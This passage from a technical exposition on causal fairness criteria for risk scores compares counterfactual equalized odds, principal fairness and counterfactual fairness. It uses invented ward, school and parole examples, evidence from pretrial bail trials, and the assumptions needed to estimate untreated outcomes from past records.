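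Even when mistakes in the outcome record are equally common in every group, they can distort the comparison if the groups have different underlying risks. In the imaginary ward in the first section, the flag caught 75% of the women and 75% of the men who would deteriorate untreated. Suppose that the record of untreated outcomes misses 20% of real deteriorations and wrongly shows one for 10% of the other patients, regardless of sex or flag. Measured against that record, the flag catches 53% of the women and 60% of the men. The gap appears because a smaller share of women deteriorate, so mistakes make up more of their recorded deteriorations (80 of 240, compared with 28 of 124 for men). To find out how much a proxy distorts the comparison, an agency needs a better measure of the harm, such as detailed case reviews, for at least a sample of cases in every group.

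### From a fair score to fair decisions

Even with the right baseline and outcome, a designer still has to choose between equal error rates, calibration and equal flag rates. Mishler and colleagues defend equal error rates by looking past the score to the decisions. They want people with the same untreated outcome to be equally likely to get treatment, whatever their group:

D ⊥ A | Y⁰

They call a violation of this condition "discriminatory disparate impact," adapting a US legal term for practices that have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group.

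1. Write the decision as D = f(S, U), where U is everything that influences the decision besides the score, such as an interview.
2. Assume that the score satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, so S ⊥ A | Y⁰.
3. Assume that among people with the same untreated outcome, U is unrelated to the score and the group together: U ⊥ (S, A) | Y⁰.
4. Then P(S, U | A, Y⁰) = P(S | Y⁰) × P(U | Y⁰). Among people with the same untreated outcome, every group has the same mix of scores and other information.
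5. The decision depends only on S and U, so it too has the same distribution in every group, and D ⊥ A | Y⁰.

Neither of the other two criteria supports a similar argument. In the imaginary ward, 200 of 1,000 women and 120 of 400 men would deteriorate untreated. A calibrated flag could select 200 women and 160 men. In both groups, 60% of the selected patients and 10% of the rest would deteriorate untreated. The flag would catch 120 of the 200 women in need (60%) and 96 of the 120 men in need (80%). If the team treats exactly the flagged patients, a woman who needs help is less likely to get it than a man who needs it. Equal flag rates have a similar defect. A flag that selects 20% of each sex, starting with the patients in need, catches all 200 women in need but only 80 of the 120 men.

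Equalizing error rates also has a drawback, explained in the section on costs: it can require a different threshold for each group. The argument also depends on step 3. Suppose the ward's original flag misses 25% of the patients in need in each group, and experienced nurses notice half of the missed women but none of the missed men. Then 87.5% of the women in need get treatment, compared with 75% of the men, although the flag meets the criterion exactly.

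Step 3 is hard to believe for bail hearings. Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe what a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, might know besides the score, starting with a police affidavit that describes the arrest. A defense lawyer may tell the judge how long the person has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family there, and the prosecutor may add details of their criminal record. That record also goes into the score, so U and S are probably related even among people with the same Y⁰. Jobs and housing differ by race for many reasons besides a person's likelihood of offending, so U and A are probably related too.

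Mishler and colleagues recognize that decision makers usually have wide latitude, but reply that the disparity can still be small if step 3 nearly holds or if decisions depend mainly on the score. The Dane County judge's decisions did not depend mainly on the score. The county ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and criminal history to estimate the risks that an arrestee will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in about 25% when the judge did.

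In Utah, judges departed from the recommendation even more often. Imai, Shin and colleagues report that judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 53% of all cases when they did not have the score and in 46% when they did. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider evidence in *Man and Machine* and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

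The argument that fair scores lead to fair decisions is strongest where a score triggers treatment almost automatically, and it is weak in courtrooms. A court that wants fair decisions has to measure the fairness of its decisions directly. Testing the score for counterfactual equalized odds would still be useful, but mainly to check that the score isn't adding a disparity of its own.

### Conditioning on both outcomes

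Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reject the focus on Y⁰ alone. They argue that a fair decision maker should treat people alike if the decision would affect them alike, and that this depends on Y¹ as well. Their criterion, *principal fairness*, requires equal treatment rates across groups among people with the same pair of outcomes:

D ⊥ A | (Y⁰, Y¹)

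When a judge decides whether to detain an arrestee, the two outcomes define four types of arrestee. Imai and Jiang illustrate the criterion with invented numbers for two groups of 500 arrestees.

| Type | Offends if released (Y⁰) | Offends if detained (Y¹) | Detained in group 1 | Detained in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
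| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The judge detains the same share of each type in both groups, so the decisions satisfy principal fairness, but they do not satisfy counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would offend if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group 1 (66%) and 160 of 260 in group 2 (62%). Among people who would not, the judge detains 60 of 210 (29%) and 60 of 240 (25%). The gap among would-be offenders arises because the dangerous type makes up 52% of them in group 1 but only 38% in group 2, and the judge detains that type more often.

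Whether this gap is unfair depends on whether Y¹ is a good reason to treat people differently. In the example, the judge is most likely to detain people who will offend whether or not they are detained, so detaining them does not prevent the crime that is being counted. Someone who thinks detention is justified only by the crimes it prevents will find this pattern hard to defend, even though it is the same in both groups. Principal fairness does not require the judge to have good reasons for treating one type more harshly than another.

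The second classroom in the previous section, where the tutor was good only at preparing boys, shows a more serious problem. Suppose 40 boys and 40 girls would fail without tutoring, and tutoring would enable all of those boys but none of those girls to pass. If the school tutors only those 40 boys, it satisfies principal fairness, because every preventable failure is a boy's and no type contains a boy and a girl whom the school treats differently. By counterfactual equalized odds, the gap is as large as it can be, because all of the boys in need get a tutor and none of the girls do. Imai and Jiang describe the types as characteristics that people have before the decision. But people's types depend on the treatment on offer, and a girl who would fail even with this tutor might pass with another.

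A defender of principal fairness could rightly reply that sending the girls to a tutor who can't help them would do them no good. The same consideration favored the patients with infections on the invented ward. However, a school that checks only principal fairness would have no warning that its tutoring fails every girl who needs it. There is a good case for conditioning on both outcomes when the treatment is fixed and scarce, but conditioning on Y⁰ alone is the better choice when an institution could improve the treatment or has a duty to respond to need.

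Principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds are equivalent if nobody can offend while detained, because Y¹ is then the same for everyone. Imai and Jiang caution that this assumption does not hold for their bail data, which include new offenses by people in detention. More generally, they prove that principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if Y¹ ⊥ A | Y⁰, meaning that among people with the same untreated outcome, treatment works equally well in each group.

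The reverse does not follow, because a judge can satisfy counterfactual equalized odds and still treat people of the same type very differently depending on their group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 preventable and 100 dangerous people. In one group, a judge detains 80 of the preventable people and 20 of the dangerous people. In the other, the judge detains 20 of the preventable people and 80 of the dangerous people. The judge detains half of the people who would offend if released in both groups, so this part of counterfactual equalized odds holds.

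### Why principal fairness is harder to estimate

To check principal fairness, an analyst needs to know how many people of each type are in each group. Koch and Imai (2026) explain in *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* that these numbers generally cannot be determined from data, even data from a randomized trial. Suppose a large trial finds that 30% of people come to harm without treatment and 20% with it. At least two very different populations would produce that result.

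| Type | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed only if untreated | 10% | 30% |
| Harmed either way | 20% | 0% |
| Harmed only if treated | 0% | 20% |
| Never harmed | 70% | 50% |
| **Total harmed untreated** | 30% | 30% |
| **Total harmed with treatment** | 20% | 20% |

In the first population, treatment helps a few people and hurts nobody, while in the second it helps three times as many and hurts a fifth of the population. We could not distinguish the two populations by running a larger trial.

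The usual solution is to assume *monotonicity*, here meaning that treatment never causes the harm (Y¹ ≤ Y⁰ for everyone). This rules out the third type and leaves only population 1. The share harmed either way is then the harm rate with treatment (20%), and the share that treatment saves is the harm rate without treatment minus the rate with it (10%). Imai and Jiang's formulas for checking principal fairness assume both monotonicity and no unmeasured confounding. But their own example includes 100 backlash cases among 1,000 people, so the formulas would give wrong answers for it.

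Monotonicity is plausible for a tutor but less plausible for detention, which can cause people to lose their jobs and homes. It is also not enough when the outcome has more than two levels, such as no offense, a minor offense and a violent one. Koch and Imai prove that analysts then need a further restriction, for example that treatment changes each person's outcome by at most one level.

This difficulty is specific to criteria that compare people of the same type. Counterfactual equalized odds avoids it because it involves only one potential outcome. It still requires strong assumptions about who went untreated, but none about how Y⁰ and Y¹ are related in the same person. Ranking people by benefit doesn't require knowing their types either, since the average benefit for people with given characteristics is the difference between their risks with and without treatment.

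### The randomized trial of a pretrial score

The Dane County trial is a rare test of whether giving decision makers a risk score makes their decisions fairer. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation only in even-numbered cases. The court assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

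Imai, Jiang and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the first year, with 12 months of follow-up. The judge saw the score in 948 cases and did not see it in 943. In each group, the judge released 705 people on a signature, without cash bail, so the score had almost no effect on the overall rate of release without cash bail.

To study fairness, the researchers estimated how much more often the judge required cash bail from men than from women of the same type, with types defined by the three levels of bail described earlier. The judge seemed harsher on men even without the score, and the score appeared to widen this gap, most clearly when the outcome was a new violent crime. The score had no statistically significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men, but this does not show that the judge had been treating the two groups equally.

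The finding about sex is tentative. The data included only 400 women, and only 109 arrestees of either sex were recorded as committing a new violent crime. The estimates also assume monotonicity and no unmeasured confounding, but the researchers did not have all the information the lawyers gave the judge. When they allowed for some hidden confounding, the results stayed broadly similar but became much less certain for women.

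Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalyzed the same early data with a method that needs neither assumption, because it uses only Y⁰ and the random assignment of the score. When people would not offend if released without bail, the judge either releases them, which is correct, or requires bail needlessly. Random assignment makes such people's share of all cases the same with and without the score, apart from chance. So if the score raises the share of correct releases by two percentage points, it must lower the share of needless bail by two points. Researchers can count correct releases directly, since those people went free and their records show no offense.

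By this method, the score made no significant difference to the judge's errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they looked separately at women and men, or at white and non-white arrestees. Following the recommendation in every case would have done worse than the judge, with more needless bail. But the method measures only how the score changed the errors, not how common needless bail was to begin with. The trial's design therefore can't establish whether the judge's decisions satisfied counterfactual equalized odds without further assumptions about how the judge chose whom to release.

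*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the county's final results for the full period of assignment and two years of follow-up. The score changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But showing judges the score did not significantly change new crime (28% with the score and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The summary does not report whether the early finding about women and men held up.

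Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The score may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in this county. Or bail may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post bail. If that estimate is right, courts using even a perfectly accurate and fair score of untreated risk would mostly impose bail on people whose behavior it doesn't change.

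## Fairness definitions that imagine a different race or sex

*Attribute-based counterfactual fairness* is the family of definitions mentioned in the first section. To apply them, an analyst imagines changing a person's race, sex or similar trait instead of their treatment. A score can satisfy these definitions but fail counterfactual equalized odds, or the reverse.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known attribute-based definition. Under this definition, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

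### Counterfactual fairness for one patient

An analyst needs a *causal model* to work out what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. This is a set of equations for how each recorded variable arises from other variables and from unrecorded background factors, U.

Suppose that doctors on an imaginary ward write down fewer of women's symptoms than of men's, even when the patients are equally ill. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let X be the number of symptoms in the chart. The analyst assumes that

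X = 6 − 2A + U

Men then average 6 recorded symptoms and women average 4. U covers everything besides sex that affects the number of recorded symptoms, mainly how ill the patient is, and it averages zero in both sexes. The ward's score adds 10 points per recorded symptom, and an alert goes off at 65. One woman has 5 recorded symptoms, so she scores 50 and triggers no alert. The three-step method that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the score she would have had as a man.

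1. *Abduction:* infer her background factors from her record. Since 5 = 6 − 2 + U, her U is 1.
2. *Action:* change her sex in the model by setting A to 0, and leave U alone.
3. *Prediction:* recalculate everything that depends on sex. She now has 6 + 1 = 7 recorded symptoms and scores 70.

As a man she would have triggered the alert, so the score is not counterfactually fair. In symbols, the definition requires that

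P(S_{A←a} = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S_{A←a′} = s | X = x, A = a)

for every possible score s and every other group a′. Here S_{A←a′} is the score the person would have had as a member of group a′. Both sides condition on the person's real record. The definition uses probabilities because in many models the record narrows down U without fixing its exact value.

Removing sex from the inputs would not help, because this score never used it directly and sex affects the score through the symptoms. A score of 60 + 10U would be fair under the model, since it gives this patient 70 as a woman or as a man. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that a score is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that group membership does not affect.

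A flag can satisfy either counterfactual fairness or counterfactual equalized odds without satisfying the other. For example, a perfect flag, which picks out exactly the patients who would deteriorate without treatment, always satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, but it violates counterfactual fairness if some of those patients would have stayed well had they been of the other sex.

Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023) give an example of the opposite kind in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*. In their imaginary country, only age affects whether people reoffend on parole, and male and female prisoners differ in age. Suppose that half of young prisoners and a tenth of older ones would reoffend if released, and that a flag marks all the young ones as high risk. Among 100 prisoners of each sex, 60 men and 20 women are young. Changing a prisoner's sex would not change their age, so the flag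 is counterfactually fair. Yet it marks 30 of the 34 men who would reoffend (88%) and only 10 of the 18 women (56%). It also marks 45% of the men who would not reoffend and 12% of the women. Loi and colleagues conclude that such a system does not discriminate by sex, but accept that its unequal error rates might be unfair for another reason.

### Allowing some effects of group membership

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of group membership on a prediction, including some that seem harmless. Loi and colleagues discuss a company that needs a fluent Spanish speaker and gives applicants a language test. Simon, who is not Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails. He would probably have passed if he had been Hispanic, so the test violates counterfactual fairness, although the company has not treated him unfairly. Loi and colleagues therefore defend the narrower claim that a process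 wrongfully discriminates against someone only if it would have treated them differently in another group, but that this difference is not enough to prove discrimination.

*Path-specific* definitions deal with such cases by separating the routes through which group membership can affect a prediction. Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* that the analyst changes the person's group along the chosen routes only, and everything else keeps the value it would have had without the change.

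Suppose the ward's score also adds 5 points for each unit of a blood marker, which for biological reasons is one unit higher in men. The patient's level is 2, so her total is 60. As a man she would have 7 recorded symptoms and a marker level of 3, for a total of 85. The hospital might decide that the marker is a legitimate influence on the score but the missing symptoms are not. It would change her recorded symptoms to 7 but leave her marker at 2, which gives 80. It would therefore count 20 points of the 25-point difference between 60 and 85 as unfair.

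The data cannot show which routes are legitimate, and one variable can lie on several. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race may affect the scores through how well schools prepared the applicants and through access to test coaching. An admissions committee might accept the first influence and reject the second, and would then need a causal model that separates their effects on the scores.

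### Definitions that also use the outcome

Counterfactual fairness takes no account of what actually happens to the patient. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, argue that this is a problem in medicine, where too low a score can leave disease untreated and too high a score can lead to needless treatment with side effects. Giving a patient the same score in both worlds is not an equal benefit if her real risk differs between them. They propose *individual equalized counterfactual odds*:

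P(S_{A←a} | X = x, Y_{A←a} = y, A = a) = P(S_{A←a′} | X = x, Y_{A←a′} = y, A = a)

The new term, Y_{A←a′}, is the outcome the person would have had in group a′. If the woman on the ward would deteriorate both as a woman and as a man, she must get the same score either way. If she would deteriorate only as a woman, the two scores may differ. The criterion still uses the recorded outcome, so it has the same problem with rescued patients as ordinary equalized odds.

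Pfohl and colleagues tried this on hospital records, with models that predicted death and long stays. They had no causal model of the hospital, so they trained a neural network to infer hidden factors and generate the record and outcome each patient would have had in another group. They then penalized the prediction model for scoring a patient's real and generated records differently when the outcomes matched. They offer no guarantee that the generated records and outcomes are accurate.

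*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) uses similar methods to explain a gap in error rates. Its main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, which wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Ordinary equalized odds can detect such a gap but not its cause. If race, prior convictions and other demographic traits were perfectly correlated in a population, a classifier that used only race would have the same error rates as one that used only prior convictions. Zhang and Bareinboim argue that this distinction matters in US discrimination law, where plaintiffs must connect a disparity to a particular practice.

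They split the gap into three parts, which the invented numbers below illustrate for false positives.

| People who do not reoffend | Flagged | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 20% | |
| The same people, if the classifier took them to be Black | 25% | Direct: 5 points |
| The same people, if they also had the prior convictions they would have had as Black defendants | 35% | Indirect: 10 points |
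| Actual Black defendants | 40% | Spurious: 5 points |

The *spurious* part comes from traits such as age that differ between the groups but are not effects of race. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the parts always account for the whole gap:

ER = ERᵈ − ERⁱ − ERˢ

ER is the total gap, and the other terms are its direct, indirect and spurious parts. The indirect and spurious parts are subtracted because they are calculated for the reverse change, from Black to white. In the example, the direct part is 5 points, ERⁱ is −10 and ERˢ is −5, so the total is 5 − (−10) − (−5) = 20 points.

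### Two criteria with the same name

An Amazon software package now uses the name "Counterfactual Equalized Odds" for this decomposition. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) presents the package as the first open-source Python package for a diverse set of causal fairness measures. Someone who wants to check the criterion of Coston and colleagues could easily run this package by mistake. Its results would contain nothing about untreated outcomes, because it uses hypothetical changes to people's race or sex and counts errors against the recorded outcome.

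| Criterion | What the analyst imagines changing | Outcome that defines an error |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds (Coston and colleagues) | Treatment | Untreated, Y⁰ |
| Counterfactual fairness (Kusner and colleagues) | Group | None |
| Path-specific fairness | Group, along some routes | None |
| Individual equalized counterfactual odds (Pfohl and colleagues) | Group | Recorded, in both worlds |
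| "Counterfactual Equalized Odds" in the Amazon package | Group | Recorded |

The package also cannot reliably separate the three parts when the classifier uses *mediators*, which are variables, such as prior offenses, that race may affect and that in turn affect the prediction. Mahajan therefore removes them, refits the classifier, and reports only the direct and spurious parts. On the COMPAS data, this increased the gap in false positive rates from 25 points to 41. The package attributed about 30 of those 41 points to race directly, but that result describes the refitted classifier, not the original. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the refitted classifier gave everyone the same prediction, so there was no gap to split.

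Nilforoshan and colleagues also use the name, in a sense closer to the original. They define counterfactual equalized odds as D ⊥ A | Y¹, conditioning on Y¹ because a college wants to know who would graduate if admitted. The original definition applies the same idea to Y⁰, and they note that their results extend to that case.

### What it means to change someone's race

The oldest objection to attribute-based definitions is that it is unclear what the imagined change consists of. Nobody can assign a person a race the way a doctor can give or withhold a drug. Nilforoshan and colleagues sum up the difficulty with the maxim "no causation without manipulation," which they credit to the statistician Paul Holland.

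*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, summarizes two further arguments. Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that these counterfactuals reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin color. Lily Hu argues that causal theories of race depend on moral and political judgments that cannot be removed. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) conclude in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that the approach can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

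The first equation for the ward treats a patient's being a woman as one fact and the doctors' dismissal of her symptoms as a separate effect. If being a woman in that society partly consists of being treated in such ways, the analyst cannot change her sex and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Defenders reply that researchers can manipulate *perceived* race or sex, for example by sending employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Kusner and colleagues treat an imagined change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva, who was also an author of the 2017 paper, is blunter in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), and sees no reason why a trait made of many parts could not have a meaningful part that acts as a cause.

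This reply works for the missing symptoms. The analyst can define the change as the doctor perceiving the same patient as a man during the examination, and researchers could study that by giving doctors case descriptions that differ only in the patient's sex. The reply works less well for a score based on a lifetime of records. Race may have affected where a person grew up, which school they attended and when they first saw a doctor, and changing the name on today's chart would not change any of that.

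### Causal models that data cannot confirm

Even when the imagined change in race or sex has a clear meaning, the answer depends on equations that nobody can fully test. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, including data from experiments, so they say analysts should treat a model as a provisional conjecture.

The choice can make a large difference for the woman with 5 recorded symptoms. Under the first model, her U would be the same if she were a man. But if some doctors dismiss most of what women tell them and others dismiss almost none of it, her record as a woman is only a rough guide to what her record would be as a man. Let ρ be the correlation between a patient's U as a woman and as a man, and suppose U has the same spread in both cases. If the values follow a normal distribution, her expected number of symptoms as a man is 6 +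 ρ.

If ρ is 1, she would have 7 symptoms and score 70, which triggers the alert. If ρ is 0, the best estimate is the male average of 6 symptoms and a score of 60, which does not trigger it. Men average 6 recorded symptoms and women 4 in both cases, so the charts look the same. An experiment that varied the sex doctors perceive would find the average gap of two symptoms but not ρ, because the doctor perceives only one sex in each examination. Silva uses a similar example to show that two models can be indistinguishable by experiment and still give different answers about who is treated fairly.

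Analysts may also disagree about which variables affect which. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal diagrams. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, therefore audit a classifier under many diagrams. They resample the data 100 times, use an algorithm to find diagrams that fit each sample and any rules the analyst sets, and measure how many predictions would switch if people's group changed.

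On artificial data, the result depended on which causal effects the researchers ruled out. When they assumed only that nothing else could affect the protected trait, changing the trait turned 58% of a logistic regression's negative predictions positive (95% interval 50% to 67%). When they instead ruled out a direct effect of the trait on one of the two predictors, the figure was 0.4% (0% to 7%). When they ruled out nothing, it was 20% (0% to 60%).

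The results for COMPAS data were much more stable. Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers without race as an input and assumed that race, age and sex could affect a person's criminal record but not the reverse. Changing white defendants' race to Black turned 27% to 42% of predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, depending on the classifier, and the intervals were narrow. This is useful evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one diagram. But for every diagram, the researchers assumed no hidden common causes and fitted linear equations that determine each person's counterfactual exactly, so the narrow intervals leave out uncertainty about ρ.

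Kusner and colleagues suggest building scores that are approximately fair under several competing models. This is sensible, but the scores may still be unfair under a model the analyst left out.

### Giving up useful predictors

Prior history is often the best predictor of future harm, but it is also among the variables that race and sex are most likely to have affected. Coston and colleagues cite this as one reason attribute-based definitions are rarely used for risk scores. To estimate them, an analyst must either leave out such predictors or specify the whole causal model. The child welfare hotline had more than 1,000 variables for each call, so specifying a complete model was not realistic.

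Kusner and colleagues offer three levels of assumptions. At Level 1, the score uses only recorded variables that group membership does not affect, though there may be no such variables. At Level 2, the analyst assumes a hidden factor, such as a student's knowledge, and estimates it from the records. At Level 3, the analyst assumes exact equations like the one for the ward, then calculates U for each person and uses it as a predictor.

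They tested these levels by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students from a survey. Level 1 was impossible because they believed race and sex had affected both college grades and entrance exam scores. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all variables included, 0.929 at Level 2 and 0.918 at Level 3. The fair predictions had errors only 5% to 6% larger, measured against grades that the researchers thought might be biased.

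So a designer doesn't have to discard prior history. Silva also argues that a counterfactually fair score can use variables affected by race or sex as evidence about the background factors. But this relies on the equations that data can't confirm, and the more information the designer keeps, the more of the model they must assume is correct.

### Withholding help from people who need it

Coston and colleagues describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents or earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school scores her as if she had been male all along, her risk may look low and she may get no tutor. They argue that the school must give her a tutor to correct the discrimination.

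Counterfactual fairness requires only that a girl get the same risk score as her imagined male self. A school that uses the score to assign tutoring could give both a high score. But it would then also have to give high scores to real boys with similar background factors who are in little danger of failing, and some of them would take tutoring places from pupils who need them.

On the ward, sexism made the woman's record understate her need, so imagining her as a man brought her closer to getting help. But sexism has increased the pupil's need itself, and imagining her as a boy makes that need disappear. Discrimination can both increase a person's need and make their record understate it.

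Counterfactual fairness is more attractive when a good prediction leads to an opportunity. Silva considers two college applicants with equal exam scores, one of whom has a disability that made the exam harder. A counterfactually fair prediction can use the scores each would have received with and without the disability, and will then rate the disabled applicant at least as highly as the other.

Silva also raises the worry that admission may not help this applicant if the course will be as hard as the exam was. He answers that institutions should share the burden of failure, for example by letting students move quickly to a program that suits them better. That is a good answer for a college or a bank, but it doesn't help the school, which already wants to share the burden and needs to know which pupils are likely to fail.

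A path-specific definition could help by treating the route from past discrimination to present need as legitimate. But the school would have to do this for every route by which discrimination makes pupils more likely to fail, and the result would be close to an ordinary estimate of untreated risk.

### Whether it reduces to demographic parity

An auditor can check demographic parity, which means equal flag rates across groups, without a causal model. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) use a two-part proof to argue that counterfactual fairness, a more elaborate definition, amounts to little more than demographic parity.

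The first half of the argument starts from a counterfactually fair score, which depends on a person only through the background factors U. If U has the same distribution in every group, the score does too, so it satisfies demographic parity. The second half starts from any score that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter treat the score's output as the background factor and use that factor as the prediction. In that model, changing a person's group doesn't change the output, so the score is counterfactually fair.

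Silva accepts the first half for simple models but rejects the second, because calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. On the ward, a score of 10 points per symptom plus 20 points for women has the same distribution in both sexes, so it satisfies demographic parity whatever ρ is. The woman with 5 symptoms gets 70. As a man she would also get 70 if ρ is 1, but 60 on average if ρ is 0, so the score is counterfactually fair only when ρ is 1. Rosenblatt and Witter say they are free to choose the causal model, but an auditor checking whether a real hospital treats women fairly cannot choose it.

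The first half has exceptions too. In the imaginary parole system, the flag was counterfactually fair but selected 60% of men and 20% of women. The proof doesn't apply there because age is a background factor that differs between the sexes without being an effect of sex.

Silva is right that the two definitions are not equivalent, but half of the proof still holds. That half implies that when U has the same distribution in every group and the score depends only on U, a counterfactually fair flag must select the same share of each group, even if one group has much greater need. If untreated risk differs between groups, equal shares conflict with equal counterfactual error rates, so a designer who wants a useful flag in these settings has to choose between counterfactual fairness and counterfactual equalized odds.

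### When only a lottery is fair

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under certain conditions, the only decision rule that satisfies counterfactual fairness is a lottery. Their Theorem 2 assumes a finite set of possible records, all of which occur. It also assumes that changing a person's group could turn their record into any record in the other group that has the same values for the traits group membership doesn't affect.

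The argument uses the example of the college that sees only race and test scores. It assumes that an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if they had been of the other race, and it then proceeds in four steps.

1. Find the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission, and call that chance p.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires p to equal the average chance of all the applicants this person might have been in the other group.
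3. None of those chances is higher than p, so their average can equal p only if every one of them is p. Everyone in the other group therefore has chance p.
4. Each remaining applicant's chance must also equal an average over that other group, so it is p as well.

The college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could use age but still not test scores. Under the same assumptions, a hospital would have to send its response team to patients at random. The theorem also covers path-specific fairness if the definition conditions on everything in the record.

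The best reply is that the theorem's conditions need not hold. In the first model of the ward, being a man adds exactly two symptoms to every record, so a woman with 5 symptoms would have had 7 as a man. The hospital could satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the alert threshold two symptoms lower for women. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare, because race usually affects different people's test scores by different amounts. The theorem also doesn't apply to some path-specific definitions, because they condition on only part of the record.

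A score based directly on U would also fall outside the theorem, but a hospital can only estimate U from the same records, and the theorem covers any rule based only on those records. Anyone who wants a counterfactually fair score that does better than a lottery therefore needs a strong assumption about how group membership changes each person's record. That assumption is hard for a hospital or a court to defend.

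### What carries over to counterfactual equalized odds

Counterfactual equalized odds uses the group label only to sort people before comparing error rates, so it avoids the difficulty of imagining a patient with a different race or sex. Someone must still decide which groups to compare and how to record membership.

The objection about untestable models also applies to counterfactual equalized odds, but less strongly. To estimate untreated outcomes from past records, analysts usually assume no unmeasured confounding, which Coston and colleagues call untestable. This assumption concerns only how people came to be treated, so it is narrower than a model of every way that race or sex may have shaped their records. A trial that withheld treatment at random would make the assumption true by design, whereas no trial could reveal ρ.

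The criterion doesn't restrict a score's inputs, so designers can keep prior history and, if the law allows it, include race or sex.

Counterfactual equalized odds also accounts for the need of the girl whom sexism has put at risk. If she would fail without a tutor, her untreated outcome is failure whatever the cause, and the score must flag girls like her as often as it flags boys who would fail without one. Ignoring the cause becomes a drawback when a high score leads to a burden such as detention. If discrimination has made a defendant more likely to offend, the criterion counts the added risk in full. A court that thinks defendants should not be penalized for the effects of discrimination against them has a reason to consider a path-specific definition, even though one is hard to estimate.

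Counterfactual equalized odds does not reduce to demographic parity either. The ward flag in the first section satisfied it while selecting a larger share of men than of women. The criterion also never requires a lottery, because a perfect flag always satisfies it. Real flags are imperfect, however, and a later section covers a separate result that Nilforoshan and colleagues prove about the drawbacks of enforcing the criterion.

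## Estimating counterfactual error rates from past records

A flag's counterfactual error rates depend on the untreated outcome, Y⁰, which is missing from an auditor's records for everyone who received treatment. The standard solution is to estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar people who were not treated. Coston and colleagues adapted this approach to risk scores, and Mishler and colleagues derived the formulas for each group's error rates. The approach depends on three assumptions.

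### The three assumptions

*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome of an untreated person is that person's Y⁰. It fails if treating one person changes another's outcome, as when a response team is busy with one patient and can't reach the next. It also fails if "untreated" covers different kinds of care. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, warn that this is especially likely in health records, which often define treatments poorly. A patient listed as untreated may have had extra visits from a worried nurse. Coston and colleagues think consistency is a reasonable assumption for child welfare calls, because investigating one family is unlikely to change what happens to another.

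*No unmeasured confounding* means that

Y⁰ ⊥ D | A, X, S

where X stands for the recorded variables. Among people with the same group, record and flag, those who received treatment would have done no better or worse without it than those who went untreated. Clinicians may still treat the sickest patients first, as long as the record contains everything that influenced both their decisions and the patients' untreated outcomes. X can include more than the score's own inputs. As Boyer and colleagues point out, an analyst can use a long list of variables to evaluate a score that needs only a handful.

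*Overlap* means that every kind of person in the data had some chance of going untreated. It doesn't require that anyone had a chance of treatment, since Y¹ plays no part in these error rates. Analysts can leave out people who were nearly certain to be treated, though the error rates then describe only the people who remain. Coston and colleagues argue that little is lost by leaving them out, because the decision maker already knows what to do in such cases. In their audit of a COVID-19 risk score at a health system in the US Midwest, Wastvedt and colleagues excluded 19 patients whose estimated chance of treatment was above 70%.

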